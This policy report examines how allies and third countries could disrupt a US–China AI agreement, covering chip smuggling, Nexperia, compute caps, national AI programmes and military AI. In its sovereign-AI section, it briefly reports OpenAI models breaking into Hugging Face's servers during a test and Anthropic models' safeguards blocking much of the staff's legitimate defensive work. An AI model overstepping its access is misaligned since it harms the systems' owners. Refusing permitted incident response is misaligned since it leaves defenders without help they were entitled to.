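If the median estimate is right, the smuggled chips could provide more than enough computing for the forbidden training run in the hypothetical inspection scheme described earlier. That run took about 69 million chip-hours, and 140,000 chips of the same speed would provide 302 million in 90 days. The smuggled chips would also be missing from the sales records that inspectors might start from.

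It is often hard to know how much of this a host government tolerates. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as states that delay commitments and align selectively to keep their options open between Washington and Beijing. Lax enforcement could be part of such a strategy, or customs officers may be unable to tell one server from another.

### Nexperia

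Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that every car needs in large numbers. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, it extended the blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law, never used before, that let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent management. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 per cent of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks.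 Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada.

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in their wider trade dispute on 30 October, at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, that the Dutch did not attend. On 1 November the White House announced that, as part of the truce, China would allow exports by the Dutch company Nexperia to resume. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

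The court's measures remained in force because neither Trump nor Karremans could lift them, and the European and Chinese parts of Nexperia kept fighting. In May 2026 Wingtech announced a claim of about €1 billion in a Chinese court (EconoTimes, *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court*, 2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies for $2 billion, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejected the allegations.

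On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million for non-compliance. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Meanwhile, the officials the court had put in charge were sounding out investors. Wingtech said these officials had proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but they denied this (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

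It is hard to say how far the Dutch government acted alone. Its order came one day after the American rule. Court papers showed that American officials had told Dutch diplomats in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to escape the blacklist. Karremans denied that Washington had prompted the order. His denial is weak evidence, because a government in his position would want its policy to look independent, as de Guiringaud admitted in 1976 that France did.

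There is better evidence that the Dutch had their own reasons. Nexperia's European managers had complained that Zhang was making the company order far more wafers than it needed from a Chinese factory he owned, and the court found good reason to doubt that he was running Nexperia properly. The government also feared that he was moving technology and production to China. These worries would have existed without the blacklist, though they might not have led to such a drastic step that week. Most likely, American pressure made the problem urgent and the Dutch chose the remedy, since Washington is unlikely to have chosen one that stopped car production in North America.

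The Nexperia case shows how an ally's decision about one company can reach the agenda of a summit within a month. It did not derail the talks between Trump and Xi. The larger quarrels that autumn were over American tariffs and Chinese limits on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the two countries would have needed a truce even without the Dutch dispute. China's export ban also did more to stop the flow of chips than the Dutch order, which had not forbidden any exports.

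### Trading chip controls for safety commitments

Washington has relaxed its chip controls before. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier rules. In July it said it would grant the licences. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He did not obtain a Chinese promise on AI safety in return, so the following bargain is hypothetical.

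Suppose the United States offers to lift its export controls if China caps its AI training runs and admits inspectors. Suppose also that China values access to American chips at 35 units, Dutch chipmaking machines at 20 and Japanese ones at 10, for a total of 65, and that it would lose 50 units by accepting the safety commitments. If every supplier lifts its controls, China gains 15 units overall and accepts the deal.

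If the Netherlands keeps its ban, the offer is worth only 45 to China, less than the 50 China would give up by making the commitments, so China refuses. China also refuses if the Dutch sell the machines before the negotiations end, because it already has 20 units of what it wanted and Washington again has only 45 to offer. An ally can spoil this bargain by being too strict or too generous. Smuggled chips would weaken Washington's offer in the same way as an early Dutch sale.

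Washington could try to make up the missing 5 units with something it controls itself, perhaps better chips, but that might harm its security more than the Dutch machines would have. It could also ask the allies first, but each additional government adds a risk of refusal. If the Dutch, the Japanese and the Taiwanese were each 90 per cent likely to agree, independently of one another, the chance that all three would agree would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

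American law also makes it easier for the United States to block an ally's exports than to make them happen. The United States can threaten a foreign company that uses American parts, but it cannot issue a Dutch export licence. If Washington agreed to allow sales to China and the Dutch kept their ban, Chinese officials might well suspect Washington of using the ban to take back its concession, since it had urged the Netherlands to restrict sales for years. Going by the positions of late 2026, though, the Dutch are more likely to sell too early than to hold out. Taiwan and Japan, which have their own security disputes with China, are more likely than the Dutch to hold out.

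### Re-exports by China's partners

China's partners could upset an agreement by passing on technology they got from China. Nuclear weapons technology has spread this way. When Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in December 2003, it handed over drawings of a Chinese bomb design that it had bought from Khan's network. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan about two decades earlier. There is no good evidence that Beijing approved the resale. The United States and China kept cooperating on nonproliferation after the discovery, and China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

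A similar leak in AI would do the most damage to an agreement like the "protocol" that Bessent described in May 2026, meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Chinese companies often supply computing infrastructure along with their models, sometimes at little or no cost, according to a former American official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. A partner could rent or resell that equipment to a group that both powers wanted to exclude. The group could download open-weight models itself, so no one would need to re-export them.

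Beijing has shown it is willing to claim authority over re-exports. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and it suspended the rule after the Busan meeting. A similar rule for AI chips would give China a way to police its partners. It would also make it harder for China to tell Washington that it was not responsible for a sale by Pakistan.

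## AI programmes outside the United States and China

A state with enough chips could train a powerful model itself instead of waiting for someone to re-export one. Of the states outside a US-China agreement, American allies and partners are the most likely to build what it prohibits.

### National programmes and foreign branches

A national AI programme is one in which the state or a domestic company owns the model and controls the computers that train it. The number of data centres or researchers in a country is a poor guide to what its government could build. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet, and the British government does not own its models. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. If the US government ordered a halt, American companies would have to stop at home and would probably stop at their foreign branches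 too.

By that test, France has the strongest known programme outside the two powers. On 29 October 2026 the Paris company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That speed is an assumption, so the real total could be half or twice as large. The estimate also excludes three further weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

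Mistral's Large 4 is good but does not lead the field. It scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 but behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Three extra weeks of training had raised Large 4's score from 28 to 41 per cent. Mistral used a 10-megawatt cluster, which its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

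On 30 July 2026 the European Union opened a call for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). The €30 billion plan combines just over €10 billion from the EU and its member states with a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, counted only about €1 billion as committed and noted that the chips would still be American. Europe also has public supercomputers. JUPITER, in Germany, was among the ten most powerful in the world in November 2026, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)).

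Programmes elsewhere are harder to compare because governments announce budgets, chip orders and models in different ways. The entries below date from 2025, and some plans have probably changed since.

| Country | Its own programme | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Isambard-AI, a public computer with 5,448 Nvidia chips | American chips; its best-known laboratory belongs to Alphabet |
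| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, a reasoning model from an Abu Dhabi university and G42 | Its developers adapted a Chinese open-weight model, Qwen |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned AI company | Washington authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips |
| Japan | A plan for about ¥1 trillion in state support over five years | Mostly American chips |
| South Korea | Five teams chosen to build national models | Nvidia promised the government and companies more than 260,000 chips |
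| India | The IndiaAI Mission, about $1.25 billion over five years, with some 38,000 chips | Mostly American chips |
| Russia | GigaChat 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the state-controlled bank Sber | Western sanctions restrict its supply of chips |

In early December 2026 the leading models were still American, and the best open-weight models were Chinese. But an ally whose models trailed at that point could still upset a later agreement.

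### What a fixed compute cap would restrain

The inspection example above used a cap of 10²⁶ operations on any one training run. Such a cap weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Then they looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Across the best models of each period, capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a fixed result therefore fell each year by a factor of

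exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The next table shows how long computers in allied countries would need to perform these operations. It assumes that every chip works on one job without interruption, which is optimistic. Mistral's chips and those of a future gigafactory perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and the older ones in Isambard-AI and JUPITER perform 4 × 10¹⁴. The gigafactory has 100,000 chips, the number the European Commission had in mind in 2025.

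| Computer | Chips | Time needed today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 531 days | 89 days | 15 days |
| Mistral's cluster, France | 4,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 121 days | 20 days | 3 days |
| One planned gigafactory | 100,000 | 12 days | 2 days | 8 hours |

JUPITER could therefore match a run at the cap in about four months without new chips. Its operators would have to turn away the scientists who use it, so the decision would be as much political as technical. A year later the same job would take less than three weeks, and a government could fit it in between other work.

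The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had only three families of four models each, and their results ranged from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold gain. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

For outsiders, the more relevant rate may be how quickly followers reduce the computing needed to match others' results. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, estimates that this requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are averaged. It forecasts a fall of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. A commenter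 on the full version on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Followers can easily beat a model whose developer used extra computing to make up for poor methods.

| Gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Operations needed after one year | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
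| 6-fold | Central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 20-fold | Expected catch-up rate, MIRI | 5 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
| 60-fold | High catch-up estimate, MIRI | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

Small programmes may gain less than any of these averages, since some improvements help much only in large training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of this kind. This would hold back a university laboratory much more than Mistral, which already trains at around 10²⁵ operations.

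A cap on compute also leaves the two powers free to improve their methods. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held constant. More than half of the progress could therefore continue under the cap. American and Chinese laboratories might work harder on efficiency because they could no longer build larger models. If they published what they learned, outsiders would benefit too.

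By December 2026 there was strong evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations was already too high to restrain much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He wants American regulators to use 10²⁵ as their threshold for large developers. I estimate that Large 4's compute would exceed that threshold.

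The disclosure started an argument among people who study compute limits. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answered that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it with the better methods developed since would still take about 10²⁶. If he is right, a cap at that level would come close to restraining today's most capable models, but only briefly.

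An agreement could instead limit a result of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and discussed the drawbacks, including that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would not weaken as training became cheaper. But inspectors can count chips without access to a model, whereas checking its loss would require testing the model itself, which Mistral would not be obliged to allow.

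### How long a two-power halt would last

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause might buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US–China halt without global enforcement, they wrote, would "fall to the next closest actor, likely in a couple of years". They cite earlier work for this but give no calculation. They also wanted to show that a halt must cover every country, which is the main purpose of their draft treaty. The estimate is therefore better treated as an informed guess than as a forecast.

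Measures of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones seem to point to a shorter time. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A Mozilla report had put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). At its launch in October, Kimi scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

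Kimi and Ergo come from the two countries that would be halting, so their lag shows how good a model a third country could download on the day the halt began. To break the halt, that country would have to improve on the model without American or Chinese help. Followers can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, but a developer that has caught up has nobody left to copy, so going from parity to a more dangerous model could take much longer than 93 days.

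Mistral's Large 4 is a better guide to what an AI programme outside the United States and China can do alone, though its results are mixed. In late October Mistral reported that the model had narrowly passed every other open-weight model on a broad index of coding agents. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had rated the preview version roughly equal to GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and found that comparable open models could do a task for less than a quarter of the price. Mistral is probably months behind the frontier in coding and further behind overall.

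Withholding chips would slow an outsider more than withholding anything else the two powers control. Mistral, JUPITER and the planned gigafactories all depend on American chip designs, and China would be the natural alternative supplier. If both refused to sell, no third country could quickly replace them, whereas other countries could supply nuclear technology in the 1970s. But an outsider could keep using the chips it already has. At the sixfold rate, after a year without new chips, it could use Mistral's cluster to match a 10²⁶ run in under two months.

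Experience under export controls supports this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules (Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*). That is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed for older chips. The controls made DeepSeek's work harder but did not keep it far from the frontier. However, DeepSeek could draw on China's large pool of engineers.

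Most other countries have fewer AI researchers than the United States and China, but researchers move more easily than chips. One of Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta, and its science team has grown from three people to about 300. A halt could make hiring easier for these countries, because researchers who disagreed with it might leave American or Chinese laboratories for a country that had not joined. The two governments could ban the research at home, but the United States would struggle to keep its researchers from emigrating.

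An outsider could therefore plausibly pass a frozen frontier in two years, but the evidence would also fit one year or five. Much depends on who improves the methods, and the yearly gains measured so far come largely from American and Chinese research. If the halt stopped that research as well as the large training runs, outsiders would have to make the gains themselves and would probably take longer.

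### Whose compute would count?

China would have to decide how much of this allied computing to treat as American. Nobody has negotiated over that question, so what follows is inference. With missiles, China could count a proportion of the allied total as American, as in the earlier example. A limit on training runs is different because anyone with a finished model's weights can copy it. If France trained a model that the two powers had agreed not to train and gave the United States the weights, American data centres could be running it within days. China would then care less about the size of France's computing capacity than about whether France would share its models.

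Chinese officials could find reasons to expect that France would hand over a model to the United States. France is a NATO ally, and the French company Mistral trains on American chips. The State Department is also building a US-led bloc for AI and chips called Pax Silica, and 35 countries have signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to Axios. Beijing could cite a signature as evidence that a country had sided with the United States, even though signing does not commit the country to handing over a model.

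The United States could respond by pointing to the events of June 2026. An American export-control directive forced Anthropic to cut off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks, as Nolan reports, and customers abroad began to worry about depending on American AI. A government treated this way has less reason to act as America's agent. But the episode also shows how much leverage Washington has over allies that rely on American technology, and Beijing might expect Washington to use that leverage to obtain a French model.

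The Emirati model K2 Think would be even harder to assign. Its developers come from a US partner country, but they built it from a Chinese model. It would count as Emirati under a rule based on ownership and as partly Chinese under one based on the model's origin.

The United States would have a similar problem with Russia, which can download Chinese open-weight models like anyone else. At the end of 2024, President Putin ordered his government and Sber to work with China on AI. If a Russian intelligence service adapted Kimi K3.1 Pro for cyberattacks, American officials might suspect China of arming a partner while keeping its own promises.

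The release of the weights would be poor evidence for that suspicion, because Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, also wants customers and would have that reason to publish regardless of Russia. Publishing the weights of its earlier K3 model would let other organisations run it on their own machines, and *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within three days. Private help would be much more suspicious, for example if Chinese engineers trained a special version for the Russian army or a Chinese company lent the army chips.

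### A release that nobody can recall

An ally that trained a forbidden model could keep it secret, share it with Washington or publish it. Publication would do the most lasting damage to an agreement, since it could not be reversed. Stock, of Mistral, presents this permanence as an advantage for customers, because once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". A government that regretted the release could order Hugging Face, the website that hosts Large 4, to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

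The bomb France tested in 1960 was available only to France, whereas a published AI model is available at once to every government, company and criminal group with enough hardware to run it. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. At one byte per parameter, the trillion parameters of Large 4 fill about a terabyte of memory, which a single server with eight recent Nvidia chips can hold. Limits on large data centres would not apply to a server of this size.

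Mistral's licence sets conditions on how others may use Large 4, but it would not stop someone willing to break the law. A later agreement could not do much about existing copies either. If a French company published a model in December and the United States and China banned models of that strength in January, the two governments could only try to stop people from improving it.

It is less clear that an open-weight release like that of Mistral's Large 4 is the act of a state, because a company published the model. Mistral first gave developers, security specialists and government authorities about three weeks to test it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company kept training the model during those weeks. If the French government knew what the model could do and had the legal power to stop the release, allowing it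 would be close to a unilateral move by France. If it had no such power, China's complaint would be about French law, which the United States could not change.

Large 4 broke no agreement, and nothing published suggests it is more dangerous than the Chinese models already available. If a much stronger model followed the same sequence, the United States and China would have about three weeks to persuade the French government.

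### The case for sovereign AI

Governments outside the two powers have reasons to build their own AI that are unrelated to disrupting a US–China agreement. "Sovereign AI" usually means a country can run important AI services on models and computers that no foreign government can switch off. According to Stock, customers in finance, manufacturing and health care above all ask for continuity, because they fear losing access to closed models. After the June directive, the European Union again stressed digital sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

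Security is another reason for governments to develop their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but safeguards blocked much of the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A European government could reasonably conclude that it should not have to depend on Chinese models, or on American models that may refuse to help, during an attack.

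Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, calls digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and predicts "synchronized mediocrity". He has a point about cost, since the gigafactories would cost €30 billion and partly duplicate what American companies already sell. But his government weakened his argument by showing that it could interrupt the supply of American products. Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result. For an American ally that doesn't want to depend on either the United States or China, a model like Large 4 is an obvious compromise.

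Middle powers also claim a role in AI safety. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the international AI summits from 2023 to 2026, and Britain set up a state institute to test advanced models. Tran gives a theoretical argument for this role. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's AI, so a capable state with ties to both could test systems and certify that they meet agreed standards. That state would not need to understand every detail of how a model works. Tran points out that medicines regulators approve drugs without a full causal explanation, relying on trials, staged approvals and monitoring after sale.

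Singapore might be able to test and certify AI models for both the United States and China. A NATO member would find it harder, because Beijing might not trust its certificates. Either country would need access to the models and enough skill to find faults in them. A country with its own AI industry is more likely to have that skill, so a government could build a large national computer partly to make AI safer. But a Chinese official who knew only how many chips the computer had could not tell what else it was being used to train.

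## Military AI in the hands of allies and partners

An ally can complicate a US–China agreement without a frontier model. Several armies with ties to the United States or China already use simpler AI in war. As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans involved in military action covers only those two countries, and neither commands the forces of Ukraine, Israel, Japan or Russia.

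Even if China kept an officer in charge of every missile battery, it could still face Japanese boats able to fire without human approval. Its generals might then question a restraint that their likely opponents do not share. They might also suspect that Washington had deliberately left it to an ally to field such weapons.

### What the existing statements reach

Armies can use AI to recommend targets, let a weapon select its own target after launch, or help command nuclear forces. Software that recommends targets analyzes phone records, images and other intelligence to list people or buildings, and a person then decides whether to attack. The person who launches a weapon that selects its own target may not know what it will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that such weapons are already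 in use. In nuclear command, AI might sort warnings of an incoming attack or advise a leader on how to respond.

Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, states have argued for more than ten years about weapons that select their own targets. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts, the GGE on LAWS, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said in September 2026, just before the group adopted its final version, that this description covers any system capable of doing so, whatever its designers intended. The chair added that it also covers a system that is given only a class of targets and picks the individual objects itself, but that a particular formation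 the attackers have identified is not such a class.

By that reading, a drone that flew to an airfield and attacked any bomber it recognised would be an autonomous weapon, but a drone that lost its radio link and kept diving at the bomber its pilot had chosen probably would not be.

| Use of AI | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Experts' text, September 2026 |
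|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending targets | Not covered | Covered, but any human approval may be enough | Not covered |
| Selecting targets after launch | Not covered | Perhaps only in major operations | Covered, but not binding |
| Nuclear command | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably covered | Not covered |

Bessent also told CNBC that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reports. That wording would restrict how the two powers conduct a major operation as well as how they launch one, but it still would not cover their allies. Most allies are parties to the CCW, but Taiwan cannot join because the UN does not treat it as a state, and North Korea has not joined.

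In late 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to extend the nuclear principle to all countries, demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those with AI, according to the United Nations. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that a committee had first approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, although it had affirmed much the same principle with China a year earlier, under Biden. Japan abstained, citing the balance between opportunity and risk (Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*). Klare describes the US government as hostile to any global regime for AI, so it may object less to the principle than to a UN text about it.

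### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine is an American partner that has received American weapons and intelligence. Its pilots fly most of their small attack drones by first-person view (FPV), watching a live feed from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres of flight, so Ukrainian and foreign companies have added software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already picked.

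On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers with such drones, which trucks had carried deep into Russia. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*, the agency spent more than a year and a half preparing the operation, called Spiderweb, and launched 117 drones at four airfields. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds a fifth target, the Ukrainka base, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

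The damage is harder to establish. The Security Service says the attack destroyed 41 aircraft, including Tu-95, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 bombers, and puts the loss at over $7 billion. Its chief, Vasyl Malyuk, had claimed only that 41 aircraft were damaged, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. OSW, a think tank in Warsaw, reports his claim that the attack eliminated 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. American officials told Reuters that week that they estimated up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten destroyed.

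Accounts of what AI did in the attack also vary. OSW describes an AI-based guidance system. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* relays a report that Ukrainian intelligence had scanned Russian bombers and trained AI to recognise them and dive. It also quotes the Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov as writing that "some drones" used automatic targeting. Malyuk spoke of combining remote operation with AI. Most likely, people flew most of the drones and software took over some of them, perhaps when the signal failed.

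Officers had chosen the airfields and the types of aircraft well in advance. Spiderweb would therefore have complied with a rule requiring only that a human be involved in launching a major operation, even if every drone had chosen which bomber to hit.

The attack mattered for arms control because it hit weapons limited by New START, which counted the Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers. (The Tu-22M3 is the Backfire, which Moscow had been keen to keep out of SALT II.) The Security Service boasted of destroying part of Russia's "nuclear triad", its land, sea and air nuclear forces. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. This gave Moscow a written basis for holding Washington responsible. The White House said Trump had not known of the operation beforehand.

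Russia retaliated against Ukrainian cities and did not attack the United States. Peace talks between Russia and Ukraine went ahead in Istanbul the day after Spiderweb, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*, but did not produce an unconditional ceasefire. Putin still made his offer on New START's limits that September.

It may do more harm to a later treaty. American satellites can count Russian bombers because they stand in the open, where cheap drones can also find them. If Russia moves its bombers into shelters, they will be safer but harder to count. This is an inference, but it fits the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. In this case, the danger comes from a partner of the state counting the bombers.

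### Israel's targeting systems

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said analysts examine every target independently. A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike.

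On either account, a person approved the strikes, so they would satisfy a loose reading of what Bessent described. They also fall outside the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon. Israeli practice would therefore not put Washington in breach of anything, but it could weaken the Shenzhen understanding by showing how little a person might have to do to count as "involved". If China's army adopted a 20-second check, American officials would find it awkward to object after arming Israel throughout the war.

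In the 1990s Israel also sold China the Harpy, an autonomous drone that circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters without further orders. When Israel took some of the drones back for work in 2004, the Bush administration objected and restricted Israel's part in the F-35 fighter programme until the two governments agreed on closer control of arms exports in 2005. China kept the drones despite the dispute.

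### Taiwan, Japan and South Korea

Three Asian governments near China were building autonomous systems in 2025, and some of these plans will have changed since.

Taiwan's shipbuilder CSBC unveiled the Endeavor Manta in March 2025, an uncrewed boat meant to carry torpedoes and explosives. In June, Taiwan's state weapons institute signed an agreement with Auterion, an American company whose software helps drones in Ukraine reach their targets. Taiwanese weapons could therefore realistically run American software.

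In August 2025, Japan's defence ministry requested ¥128.7 billion for SHIELD, a plan to defend the coast with large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and boats. The ministry had published guidelines on AI in military equipment that June, and the government has long said that it will not develop lethal weapons that work without meaningful human involvement. If Japan keeps this promise, it will follow a stricter standard than the one Bessent reported, although nobody has asked it to join the understanding.

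The oldest example is South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin presented in 2006 for the border with North Korea. It can detect and track people. According to some accounts, it also has an automatic firing mode, but the company said that a human operator had to approve each shot. An observer across the border could not tell which mode was on. Under the experts' reading, which is based on what a weapon can do, a gun able to fire by itself would count as autonomous even if its owner never used that mode.

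### Russia, North Korea and Pakistan

Russia also uses autonomous drones built with Chinese parts. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone's computer was a Chinese product built around an Nvidia processor. The computer is poor evidence of orders from Beijing, since anyone could buy one, just as the Nvidia chip does not show that the United States approved of the V2U's attacks.

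Complete weapons are more incriminating. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies that it said had worked with Russian firms to develop and produce the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone. China says it supplies no lethal weapons to either side and controls exports of drones with military uses. Even if the Treasury is right about the companies, that would not prove that China's leaders chose to arm Russia.

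North Korea's state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped suicide drones and called AI and uncrewed weapons a top priority. The reports gave no evidence of how well the drones worked, and it is unclear where their parts came from. Russia is as plausible a helper as China, so if such a drone killed South Korean soldiers, American officials could suspect either patron.

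Pakistan depends on China more heavily. China supplied 81 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024, including fighters and armed drones, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Pakistan and India both used many drones when they fought in May 2025, but there is no good public evidence that Pakistan's drones selected their own targets. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, and it has a clear interest in one because India can spend far more on such weapons.

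### A collision in the Taiwan Strait

In this hypothetical case, an uncrewed Japanese patrol boat strikes a Chinese coastguard ship in the Taiwan Strait at night, breaking its rudder and injuring three sailors. The patrol boat carries a gun but has not fired it. The Chinese crew pulls the wrecked patrol boat aboard and finds American software on its computer. Beijing must judge whether the collision resulted from a malfunction, a Japanese attack or an attack that Washington approved.

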